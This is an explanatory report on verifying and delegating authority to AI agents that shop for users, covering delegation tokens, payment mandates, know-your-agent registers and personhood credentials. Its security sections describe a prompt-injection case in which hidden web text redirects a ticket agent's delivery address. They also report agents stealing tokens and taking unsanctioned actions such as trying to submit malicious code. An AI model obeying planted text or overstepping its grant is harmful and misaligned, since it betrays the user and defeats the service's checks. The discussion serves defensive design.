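The assistant gives the ticket agent the token number, both restrictions and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁. The ticket agent can use s₂ to add a further restriction, but it can't remove "at most 4 seats", because that would require s₁. The issuer, who knows k, repeats the calculation and checks whether the final code matches. The drawback is that a shop without k has to ask the issuer to run this check.

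Narrowing each grant doesn't limit the total. The assistant could authorize a ticket agent to spend $400 and a hotel agent to spend another $400. Each grant would be smaller than Maya's $600, but together they would exceed it. Somebody has to keep a shared tally, and the ticket shop can't, because it never sees the hotel booking.

### Gaps in the chain, and how to revoke it

Under the token exchange standard, a service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. If the shop has banned an agent and later finds it in the middle of a chain, the standard does not allow the shop to refuse the order for that reason. The shop also sees only the final scope, not the scope each agent passed to the next.

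Several proposals from 2026 try to fill these gaps, though none is yet a standard. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the authorisation server writes the chain without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the task, and proposes an ordered record that includes the limits set at each step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) would have each agent sign its own step, so that an auditor could later verify that the agent took part. This design can show a service the full chain, selected parts of it or only the current actor. A company may want to hide from its suppliers which other firms' agents worked on an order, but hiding those agents also prevents a shop from screening for them.

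Chains that cross company boundaries are even harder. McGuinness (2026) finds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications supply useful parts but no consistent way to represent who acts for whom. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses the same "sub" and "act" fields for the principal and the agent in another type of token, so there is some agreement on the basic layout. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well but lacks a way to manage longer chains.

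Revocation is most likely to surprise users. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. If Maya revokes the assistant's authority ten minutes after the ticket agent receives its one-hour token, the ticket agent can keep buying for another 50 minutes unless the server has been set up to pass the revocation on. One example in the standard uses a token that lasts only 60 seconds, which limits the problem but means that a long task needs a steady supply of new tokens.

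Cancelling everything downstream isn't always right either, because two people may have authorised the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that treats delegations as a network and revokes individual links. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of delegations still leads to it. They also point out that an action can go through after its approval has ended. A message may already be in a queue when the user withdraws permission, or an agent may retry an order without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. The shop should therefore check for revocation when it takes payment, even if it checked when the agent put the seats in the basket.

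### Credentials that the agent carries

An OpenID provider that takes part in every login can build a detailed picture of what a user's agents do. South and colleagues consider this a serious privacy drawback of their own design. They also expect users to find it tedious to authorise an agent separately at each service, much as they do when setting up a new email program.

Verifiable credentials, a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium, avoid some of this. An issuer signs a set of claims once, and the user or agent stores the signed credential and presents it where needed. The shop can check the signature without contacting the issuer. Some versions let the holder reveal only selected claims, so the ticket agent could prove that it may spend up to $240 without disclosing Maya's name or her other weekend plans.

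OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one recipient. Developers would have to rebuild much of this for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues favour combining the two, for example by putting a verifiable credential inside an ordinary agent ID token. Whatever the format, a shop that checks the credential offline can't learn that Maya revoked it this morning. This hardly matters for a free museum booking, but it probably does for 40 concert seats.

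### Consent to one purchase

A general permission to shop doesn't show that the user agreed to a particular purchase. Payment systems can give better evidence by having the user sign each transaction. Blackburn and colleagues compute a fingerprint of details such as the payer, the payee, the amount and the currency, and tie the user's approval to that fingerprint. If the amount changes afterwards, the approval no longer matches the transaction.

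Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. It records consent in signed statements called mandates. If Maya is present, the shop prepares and signs a cart listing the exact seats and price, and Maya approves it with her own signature, typically from a key stored on her phone. The approved cart is called the cart mandate. An agent that changes four seats to 40 would need a new signature from Maya.

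If Maya expects to be asleep when the tickets go on sale, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It contains conditions, such as a price limit and an expiry time, and the agent's plain-language description of what it understood her to want. The agent can complete the purchase once the conditions are met. A shop that isn't sure whether its offer fits can ask for Maya to come back and confirm. Another record, the payment mandate, shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

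An intent mandate is weaker evidence than a cart mandate, because Maya never saw what she bought. If she asked for "tickets when the band announces a show, under $60 each" and set no maximum number, an order for 40 seats would fit her words. The mandate could also still work months after she lost interest in the band. A short expiry time and a cap on the total would help with both problems, and a shop could reasonably require them for purchases made while the user is absent.

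Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and published it in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests much as it would under Web Bot Auth, and the signature includes a single-use number and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also attach information that helps the shop recognise an existing customer, as well as payment details linked to the same single-use number.

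The key behind that signature belongs to the agent, which can sign whether or not the user is online. The signature is good evidence that an approved agent is making this payment request, but evidence that Maya agreed to the purchase must come from elsewhere, such as spending instructions she confirmed when she added her card. A shop could sensibly use both protocols, one to recognise the agent and the other to keep a record of what the user signed.

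### What governments can already establish

In February 2026, the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Its open questions included how to handle "on behalf of" delegation and how to link an agent's identity to a human's. The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles based on them in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026).

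Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should become involved as the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should go into a record that it can't alter. A borrowed password satisfies almost none of these tenets. A three-token design like that of South and colleagues satisfies many of them, although the record of actions depends on the shop. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully satisfy every tenet.

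The World Bank gave a more specific assessment in a webinar on 11 November 2026. Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the bank, rated how well existing public infrastructure can answer the questions that a government service should ask before it lets an agent act. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports the ratings:

| What the service needs to establish | Rating |
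| --- | --- |
| Who is approving the action | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
| Whether someone may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this action is within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

These are one specialist's judgements, not measurements, and countries differ. Finland, for example, already runs Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, which lets other services check in real time whether a person may act for someone else or for an organisation. Still, the pattern fits the technical evidence, since logins have been developed over decades, while permission for a specific action depends on formats that people are still drafting.

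Eichholtzer recommended that every grant record who the principal is, who gave the authority, who may use it, the permitted acts, the limits, the period of validity, and whether the holder may pass the authority on. It should also record whether the authority is individual or joint, because a delegation token signed by one parent may not be enough for a decision that legally needs two.

### A signature is not understanding

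If every check succeeds, the shop knows that someone or something used Maya's private key to sign a permission for this agent. It doesn't know whether Maya read the permission, or even whether she was present when it was signed.

An agent may be able to sign with its user's key. NIST warns about agents that run on a person's own computer under that person's account, because they can do much of what the user can do. If ordinary programs on that computer can use the signing key, the agent could issue its own delegation credential. A key locked in a phone's security chip, which requires a fingerprint for each signature, is considerably better because it provides evidence that someone who can unlock the phone responded to a prompt. If Maya has added her teenage son's fingerprint to the phone, he could also approve a signature.

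People also approve things they haven't read. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which a criminal sends login prompts to a phone until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks for permission too often trains its user to approve requests without reading them. Some tools also let an agent ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST notes that an agent could use this to request a password. The agent could then impersonate the user, which delegation was meant to prevent.

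Eichholtzer's remedies are consent screens in plain language and human confirmation for high-risk acts. For the ticket order, a screen reading "Buy 4 seats for Friday, $240, no refunds" is much better than "Allow Assistant to manage purchases?" The shop could also ask for live confirmation of unusually large orders. But no signature format can show whether the user approved carefully, so the shop has to judge from the amount, the wording and how recently the user signed.

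A user's careless approval may be enough for some purposes. People are often bound by contracts they didn't read, and the shop may mainly want to know who will bear the loss. South and colleagues discuss apparent authority, a doctrine that can make a principal responsible for an agent's actions if a reasonable outsider would have believed the agent had permission. Courts developed the doctrine for human agents, and how it applies to AI is unsettled, but a signed delegation gives the shop stronger evidence of permission than appearances alone.

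A delegation credential may also give the shop duties. South and colleagues compare delegation checks to the security procedures in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by 49 US states. If two parties agree on a procedure and one doesn't follow it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. On this reading, a shop that agreed to check Maya's limits but didn't could have trouble holding her to 40 seats.

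### Stolen tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. The customers had already authorised Drift, and the tokens worked for whoever held them, so the attackers did not have to break into Salesforce or trick each customer. The attackers searched the copied data for more secrets, including passwords and keys to cloud services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the copying began.

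Salesforce saw what looked like an authorised application. Shorter-lived tokens and narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. Tying each token to a private key might have prevented it, but only if the attackers couldn't also reach the key. A thief who controls the computer on which an agent runs can often use the agent's software to sign requests without copying the key.

Token exchange can make a theft worse. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorisation server doesn't check which program is asking, anyone who holds a stolen token can trade it for others. AI agents can steal tokens as well as have them stolen. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents did this and also moved between internal systems, according to *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026). An agent that finds a working token in a log file can try it at once, so the people running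 a service should scan its logs for tokens before they work on more exotic attacks.

### A valid agent, misled

An attacker can exploit Maya's credential without stealing it by tricking her agent into misusing it. AI models receive both instructions and information as text, so an attacker can put text on a web page that the agent mistakes for instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose the ticket agent visits a fan site to compare seats, and hidden text on the page tells it that buyers must send their tickets to a certain email address for validation. The agent buys four seats within its budget and enters the attacker's address for delivery. Checking the credential doesn't reveal the attack, because the signatures are valid, the key is right and the order is within scope.

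PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* also says that, in business software, a manipulated agent can do something unintended without exceeding its permissions, and the application receives an authorised request from a valid identity. This is a version of the confused deputy, an old security problem in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong party.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that may grant authority. A web page can supply the time of the show, and a trusted address book can supply evidence of where Maya wants her tickets, but neither should be able to approve a new recipient, however official its wording. Ordinary software outside the AI model should enforce this by comparing the order with the grant. If Maya's delegation token had included her own email address as the only permitted destination, the shop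 would have rejected the attacker's address.

The token's designer should therefore first lock the details an attacker would most like to change. For a payment, these are usually the payee and the amount, and for tickets the recipient matters as much as the price. But South and colleagues warn that if an AI model also translates the user's instructions into rules, an attacker could use hostile text to manipulate the translation and produce a permission that is too broad from the start. Biometric Update's account of the NIST tenets likewise describes the confused deputy as a problem that needs several measures at once, including narrow access and decisions by fixed rules.

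Agents can also exceed their instructions without being misled. Bhushan reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One tried to contribute malicious code to a public software project. The agents could take these actions because their test environment allowed more than anyone intended, not because they had escaped from it.

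The ticket shop can't see what its customers' agents have been reading, but it can send Maya a confirmation through a channel the agent doesn't control and hold the tickets for an hour before releasing them. If the order contains an address she doesn't recognise, she still has time to cancel.

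## Registering agents under a named owner: know-your-agent schemes

A delegation credential ties an agent to whoever controls a signing key, but the ticket shop may still not know who that is. Know-your-agent (KYA) schemes are meant to link the agent to a named owner. A provider checks the owner's identity, records the agent's public key and what the agent may do, and answers queries from services about the agent. Banks do similar checks under know-your-customer rules, and several KYA providers already sell those checks. The shop may learn only that the provider has the owner's name on file and could produce it in a dispute.

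### Where the idea came from

Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes the proposal as a lasting identifier, like an aircraft's tail number, that comes with safety certifications, the deployer's identity and a history of incidents.

The name "Know Your Agent" seems to date from 2025. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, credits Tomer Jordi Chaffer with coining it that year for a blockchain-based identity framework that covered only agents. RNWY's *Know Your Agent* instead says the term took hold in early 2025 through research at MIT and the work of two identity-checking companies, Sumsub and Trulioo. RNWY, which registers agents on a blockchain, counted at least a dozen major players in the field by January 2026.

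Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, lists four things that KYA needs at a minimum:

1. An identity for the agent that services can verify cryptographically.
2. A link to the principal that authorises it.
3. The purposes and limits of its authority, and how the principal can revoke it.
4. Records that show whether it stayed within its mandate.

Chaffer allows the principal to be an individual, an organisation or a "system", so an agent that answers to another program could meet all four requirements. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) has a stricter version, in which a scheme must identify the legal person ultimately behind the agent and whoever can pause it or put things right when something goes wrong. But a company is a legal person, so a scheme can satisfy this version without naming a human.

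Other kinds of products also use the "know your agent" (KYA) label. Quadri's KYA software scores agents, users and service accounts and keeps tamper-evident records of what they do. That may be useful to the company running the agents, but it isn't a register that a ticket shop can query. Because the label covers different products, it makes sense for buyers to ask which checks a KYA product performs.

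### One enrolment and one query

VeryAI sells a KYA platform called AG9 that identifies owners by the palm of the hand. Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users* gives the company's account of how it works. For Maya and her ticket agent, enrolment would go like this:

1. Maya opens the VeryAI app and scans a QR code that belongs to the agent.
2. The app shows her what the agent will be allowed to do.
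3. She scans her palm to confirm.
4. VeryAI registers the agent with its declared identity, its owner and its permitted behaviour, and gives it a signed credential.

VeryAI's record might then contain something like this (the field names are illustrative):

```
{
  "agent_key": "q7Hd...",
  "owner": "u-20417",
  "owner_check": "palm scan, 1 December 2026",
  "may": "buy tickets, up to $240 per order",
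  "ask_owner_above": "$100",
  "expires": "1 March 2027",
  "status": "active"
}
```

A few days later the agent orders four seats for $240. The shop checks that the agent holds its private key, then asks VeryAI whether the agent is registered to a verified human. VeryAI says platforms get this answer in under two seconds. Because a payment counts as a sensitive action, Maya also gets a phone notification and approves the order with another palm scan.

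Like the signed cart in Google's payment protocol, the second scan ties Maya's approval to this particular order, but she has to be awake to do it. A palm scan doesn't contain a name, so if the shop wants somebody it can bill, it should ask whether the provider has also checked an identity document.

### What the schemes check

"Verified owner" can refer to the company that wrote the agent, the customer who pays for it or the person currently holding the phone. The difference matters to the ticket shop because a check on the developer, such as an operator's signature, doesn't show whether the agent is acting for the teacher or the tout.

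Sumsub's product screens traffic instead of relying on a register of agents. According to Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity*, it detects automated visitors, estimates their risk and, in riskier cases, asks for a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. An agent rated low-risk may therefore pass without anyone confirming its owner. Business News This Week's *Sumsub Expands Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a module for agents inside companies, which Sumsub added in October 2026. If an agent tries to approve an invoice above a set limit, for example, the module can require a liveness check from an authorised person.

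The identity-checking company Shufti keeps a register of agents. Help Net Security's *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions* (2026) reports that it links each agent to a person or business that Shufti has verified, and that the owner sets permitted actions, limits and an expiry date. A request outside those limits triggers a selfie check. According to RNWY, Trulioo's "Digital Agent Passport" begins with the developer, then locks the agent's code and records the user's consent. The credit bureau Experian has announced a token that links a verified consumer, their device and their agent, but The Paypers' *Experian launches Agent Trust for agentic commerce* reported that it was still in development, with no release date.

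KYA-OS is a specification rather than a service. Vouched, an identity-checking company, donated it in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops open standards. It gives agents identifiers that don't depend on a central register and expresses permissions as delegation credentials. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* sets out three levels of conformance. Level 1 works with existing logins. Level 2 adds full checks of the new identifiers, delegation credentials and support for revocation. Level 3 adds management of the agent throughout its life and an audit trail that can't be altered. A shop needs to know which level an agent supports, because at Level 1 the owner may have no standard way to withdraw permission. Under KYA-OS, whoever issues the credential is left to check the human.

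| Scheme | Whom it checks | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sumsub AI Agent Verification | The person present | When automated activity looks risky |
| VeryAI AG9 | The person whose palm it scanned | At enrolment and before sensitive actions |
| Shufti KYA | A person or a business | At enrolment, with a selfie for requests outside the limits |
| Trulioo Digital Agent Passport | The developer, then the user's consent | Before issue, with later checks on transactions |
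| KYA-OS | Whomever the credential's issuer checked | Depends on the issuer and the level |

Most of the information here about know-your-agent schemes comes from the companies that sell them. VeryAI says its product creates an "unbreakable chain of accountability", and Sumsub says it was the first to bind agents to verified humans at scale. No independent test of either claim appears to be public. Shufti's selfie check has an outside certification, iBeta Level 3, for resisting fakes presented to the camera, but the certification doesn't cover the link between the face and the agent. Before signing a contract, a shop could run a crude test of that link by having one employee enrol an agent and give its private key to a colleague in another city, then seeing whether the provider notices.

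### A register that anyone can join

ERC-8004, a standard for public registers of AI agents on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company controls), works without a provider. Anyone with a wallet (in effect, a key pair with an account on the ledger) can add an agent, and nobody checks who they are. One register holds the agents' identities, and another holds feedback on them. The standard also includes a third, for independent checks on agents' work, which was not yet running on the main networks when researchers studied the system.

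For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback event on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also collected the files that the entries point to, the transaction fees, and records of payments to agents. The data covers 173,473 agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
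| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of leaving feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

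Most entries are placeholders. The same stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 of them, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets own 58.5% of the agents. Counting wallets doesn't give the number of people either, because platforms register agents for others. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses.

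The ratings are easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it to zero, and the register accepts numbers far larger than that. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick, but on each chain the median agent would still need only one more perfect score to pass 90. The standard warns against using the plain average and expects other services to filter the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that the system for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

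The only built-in protection against self-review is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it. The owner can get around this by opening another wallet. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

### How the study flagged Sybils, and how it could be wrong

To find reviewers who might be the same party, Xiong and colleagues looked at who first put money into each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet generally needs someone to send it some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, the researchers put B and C in the same group. They linked groups across the three blockchains and ignored cases where the first funder was an automated contract.

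Xiong and colleagues then checked whether the method flagged feedback less often when it came with a declared proof of payment. On Base, it flagged 92.6% of the records with a declared payment (713 of 770) and the same share of those with no evidence of any interaction (112,921 of 121,970). They conclude that the declaration is worthless as evidence, because nobody verifies it and a reviewer can write anything there.

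That conclusion is probably right about the unverified field, but the matching percentages don't show that the payments were invented. The study's appendix traces 669 of the Base records to actual payments, all but one of which went to the same address, an escrow account that a marketplace for agents uses for all its jobs. One party may have been paying itself through the marketplace to make its reviews look genuine. Reviewers may have copied the codes of other people's payments from the public ledger. Or the reviewers may have been real customers whom the method flagged because the same company had set up their wallets.

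This last possibility is the method's main weakness. Thousands of strangers can have the same first funder if they all bought their first coins from the same exchange, or if an app pays its new users' fees. Xiong and colleagues exclude contracts for a similar reason, but they don't describe such an exclusion for exchanges' ordinary wallets or give a false-positive rate. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes the problem worse, because a long enough chain may well end at an exchange. The method can also miss real Sybils, since a careful operator could fund each wallet from a different source or use a contract.

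The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 feedback records, about three-quarters of that chain's total. These wallets are very unlikely to have belonged to independent customers.

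Coordinated feedback isn't always an attempt to inflate scores. When the researchers removed the flagged feedback from agents that also had other reviews, the median score on Ethereum fell by 11 points, as expected if the flagged reviews were flattering. On BNB Smart Chain, it rose by 9.1 points. Some of the flagged wallets there may belong to an automated rating service that gives low scores, which would still be one party with many votes but would not be fraud.

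So the exact percentages are somewhat doubtful, and 92.6% is not a measured rate of fake reviews. This hardly matters for the ticket shop, because even if every flag were wrong, one person could still register a thousand agents and review them from a thousand wallets for a few dollars. Neither an entry in an open register nor a good reputation there shows that a separate human stands behind the agent, since the entry requires only a small fee and the reputation may come from somebody paying it repeatedly.

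### Who checks the registrar?

A shop that relies on a KYA provider has to trust the provider's checks instead of doing its own. Banks are legally required to identify their customers, and regulators can fine them if they don't, but KYA providers are accountable mainly to their clients. They also earn money from enrolments, so a strict provider may lose business to a lax one.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that no digital identity framework yet verifies an AI agent or links the agent's actions to its principal's authority. Until one does, the paper predicts that agents will be registered through accredited or private registries. It leaves each government to decide whether to run its own register or require an accredited one.

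*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a work of US legal scholarship, proposes compulsory registration for any agent that takes economically significant actions. Each agent would be registered under a special legal entity with a human principal behind it. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials and could share liability if they didn't, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. In ordinary dealings, businesses would see only the entity, but investigators could find the human. The scheme would give businesses and owners a good reason to take registration seriously, but somebody would still have to audit the body that keeps the register.

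Others want to avoid a central registrar. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) reports that Billions, a blockchain identity company, lets third parties make public statements about an agent, so that people can verify what is known about it without trusting the agent itself. The feedback on ERC-8004 suggests how this can go wrong if nobody checks who makes the statements.

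In the meantime, a shop can use its contract with the provider to make up for some of the missing supervision. It can ask for outside audits, the provider's record of wrongly accepted owners, and compensation if the person on file turns out not to exist. The provider's willingness to pay compensation is probably more informative than its marketing. Detecting deepfakes and stolen documents during the identity check is a separate problem, as is finding the people behind a registered company.

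### After registration: sold, copied or abandoned

Registration records who owned an agent on the day it was registered, but the owner can change. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the buyer keeps its ratings. RNWY warns that a fraudster could buy a three-year-old identity with a flawless history and use it to cheat people. RNWY's product adds a second token that nobody can transfer, so selling the first leaves the two visibly in different wallets. But a seller could hand over the private key to the wallet that holds both tokens, and RNWY concedes that an owner could also rent out access.

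A named scheme works better when an agent is sold. If Maya sold her ticket agent to the tout, VeryAI would still send its palm-scan requests to Maya, so the tout would need her cooperation for every large order. Smaller orders that need no approval would go through under her name until the registration expired.

An agent can also change while its owner stays the same. Hu and colleagues argue that agents differ from aircraft in this respect, because modifying an aircraft requires a new certification and leaves physical traces, whereas an operator can silently replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory. They conclude that reputation can't work for such agents. This is a strong argument against star ratings but a weaker one against named ownership, since Maya remains answerable whichever model her agent runs on. However, her consent may be out of date if, for example, she approved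 an agent that always asked before paying and an update made it stop asking.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose to tie a registration to both the operator and the agent's code, because a key alone doesn't guarantee who operates the agent or what code it runs. Hu and colleagues see promise in this approach but point out that somebody has to decide how large a change to the agent must be to cancel the registration. An agent's memory may change with every conversation, and if each change cancelled the registration, Maya would have to scan her palm again each time.

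Copies are harder to detect because they can share a private key. They all match the same entry, so the provider confirms every one. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes anchoring identities in hardware, which should make copying harder. But that would tie each identity to a device, and a tout can buy thirty devices. A provider could also tell the shop when several agents have the same owner, but it wouldn't know about agents the owner had registered with a competitor.

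Agents need an end date in case their owners abandon them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends managing an agent's identity from its creation to a decommissioning that others can verify. Shufti's credentials expire, and KYA-OS covers the agent's whole life cycle, but only at Level 3. An expiry date does little good if the registration renews automatically with a subscription the owner has forgotten. The provider should require the owner to confirm the agent in person every few months, and switch it off if nobody responds.

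## Proving that the owner is a real person, counted once

A know-your-agent register can give the ticket shop the name of someone to hold responsible. To enforce a limit of four seats per person, though, the shop only needs to know that a real person is behind the order and that the same person wasn't behind the previous thirty. A credential can show both without revealing who the person is, but only if its issuer can reliably limit each person to one credential.

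### Why somebody has to do the counting

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under conditions that large networks don't meet. The proof is about computers that know each other only through messages. Such a computer can accept an identity that an authority has certified, that the computer has tested itself, or that other accepted identities vouch for. Douceur examines the limits of testing and vouching when there is no authority.

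Two strangers who communicate only by message can show that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. The ticket shop could send each buyer a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. It has to make the puzzle easy enough for the slowest honest buyer, so a tout with thirty times that buyer's computing power can pass as thirty people. If the shop tests buyers at different times, a tout with one ordinary computer can solve the puzzles one after another, each under a new name, with no limit on the number of false names.

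Vouching has similar problems. Suppose the shop accepts anyone whom three existing members vouch for. A tout who controls three accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of invented ones. If 100 honest members test newcomers at different times, even a tout with no accomplices can use one computer to gain 33 identities by showing a different one to each group of three.

To rule all this out, every participant would need nearly the same resources, everyone would have to test every identity at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. The proof also assumes that messages between honest participants always arrive, which favors the defenders.

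The result doesn't apply to checks made in person, because Douceur excludes physical links between participants, which would identify them as distinct. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification by a trusted authority was the defence researchers cited most often. The hard part of certifying people is ensuring that each person gets only one identity, and the survey notes that Douceur offers no method for this.

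### A credential without a name

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, define a credential for this purpose. With it, an issuer certifies that it believes the holder to be a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. A system of such credentials has to meet two requirements:

- **Credential limit:** The issuer gives each person at most one credential. It also makes credentials expire or checks the holder again from time to time, so that a stolen or transferred credential doesn't work forever.
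- **Unlinkable use:** The holder appears at each service under a pseudonym that works only there. Services can't connect the pseudonyms or trace them to the holder, even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

A national digital identity card may meet only the first requirement. Estonia's card lets people sign contracts online, but it isn't meant to hide which cardholder is signing.

Adler and colleagues sketch one way to meet both. If Maya enrolled with a tax number, it would work like this:

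1. The issuer checks that nobody has already used this tax number to enrol, then marks it as used.
2. Maya's phone creates a key pair, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys without recording whose it is.
3. At the ticket shop, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is "I hold a private key that matches some key on the issuer's list."

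The shop learns that someone on the list is present but not who, though a code called a nullifier can let it recognize when the same credential is used again.

The design has to allow for mistakes and lost phones. If the issuer records when it marked the tax number and when it added the key, the matching times could reveal which key is Maya's. If it keeps no link between the number and the key, it can't tell which key to cancel when she loses her phone. If it just gave her a new credential, anyone could collect several by reporting losses. Short expiry dates help because Maya can wait for the old credential to expire before she gets another.

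Adler and colleagues base their case on the inability of AI systems in 2024 to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Neither limit is guaranteed to last. The offline limit matters most at enrolment, and an issuer that enrols people entirely by video call or uploaded photo cannot rely on it.

### Why Adler and colleagues want several issuers

If anyone could get unlimited credentials, the shop couldn't enforce its limit. A single issuer that gave each person exactly one credential would solve that problem but have great power over people. Someone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without, and someone who lost a credential could not turn to a competitor. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers, each with its own limit of one per person. People could choose between them, and competition might push the issuers to improve.

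The drawback is that one person can hold several credentials. If the shop accepts five issuers and sells four seats per credential, a buyer with a credential from each can get 20 seats. The shop could accept fewer issuers or sell fewer seats per credential, but either change would affect honest buyers too. The issuers could also compare their records to find duplicates, though Maya may have chosen one issuer to avoid contact with another.

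The paper's 32 authors disagree on whether to build on government documents, biometrics or vouching, which is a reason for a service not to base its whole check on one method.

### Agents whose owners stay anonymous

Adler and colleagues also expect some AI agents to deceive people by openly presenting themselves as agents but claiming to act for users who don't exist. A personhood credential would let an agent show that a real person has delegated to it. If the agent caused harm and that person did nothing about it, the service could suspend the credential, and the person would be unable to vouch for agents there for a while.

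The same credential could reveal that several agents have one principal. In an auction, for example, one buyer might send five agents with very low offers to convince the seller that the item is worth little. A service that can link the agents can spot this without knowing the buyer's name.

Adler and colleagues think voluntary verification could still be informative. People with trustworthy agents have a reason to verify them, so a service may come to suspect agents whose owners don't. This argument works only if honest people can easily get a credential. Where many can't, a missing credential may mean only that the owner has no passport or lives far from an enrolment centre.

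An anonymous credential also leaves a victim with nobody to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that legal liability usually requires an identifiable principal, and that some services will need to know whom an agent represents. Suspension may be enough to enforce the ticket shop's seat limit, but it won't recover the money from a disputed order.

### Scanning irises

World, the project behind World ID, uses iris scans to try to count each person once. Maya would visit an Orb, a device that photographs her irises and checks that she is a living person. Software turns the photographs into iris codes, strings of bits that describe the texture of each iris. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) explains that the system then compares her codes with all those on file and enrols her only if none is too similar. It has to look for similar codes as well as identical ones because two scans of the same eye differ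 slightly.

World splits each iris code into pieces held by several organisations. Each piece looks random by itself, and the organisations compare codes without putting the pieces together, a method called multi-party computation. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) names the software company Nethermind and several universities as participants. According to Biometric Update, the 2025 version reveals only whether a new code matches and can make 50 million comparisons a second. At that rate, comparing one code with 18 million others takes less than half a second, and comparing it with a billion takes 20 seconds.

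More than 18 million people now hold World's "Proof of Human", according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). World had given a figure of nearly 18 million in March, after announcing 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, so growth seems to have slowed since its early years. The current total is about 0.2% of the world's population and far below the company's early goal, which MIT Technology Review (2022) reported as a billion sign-ups by 2023.

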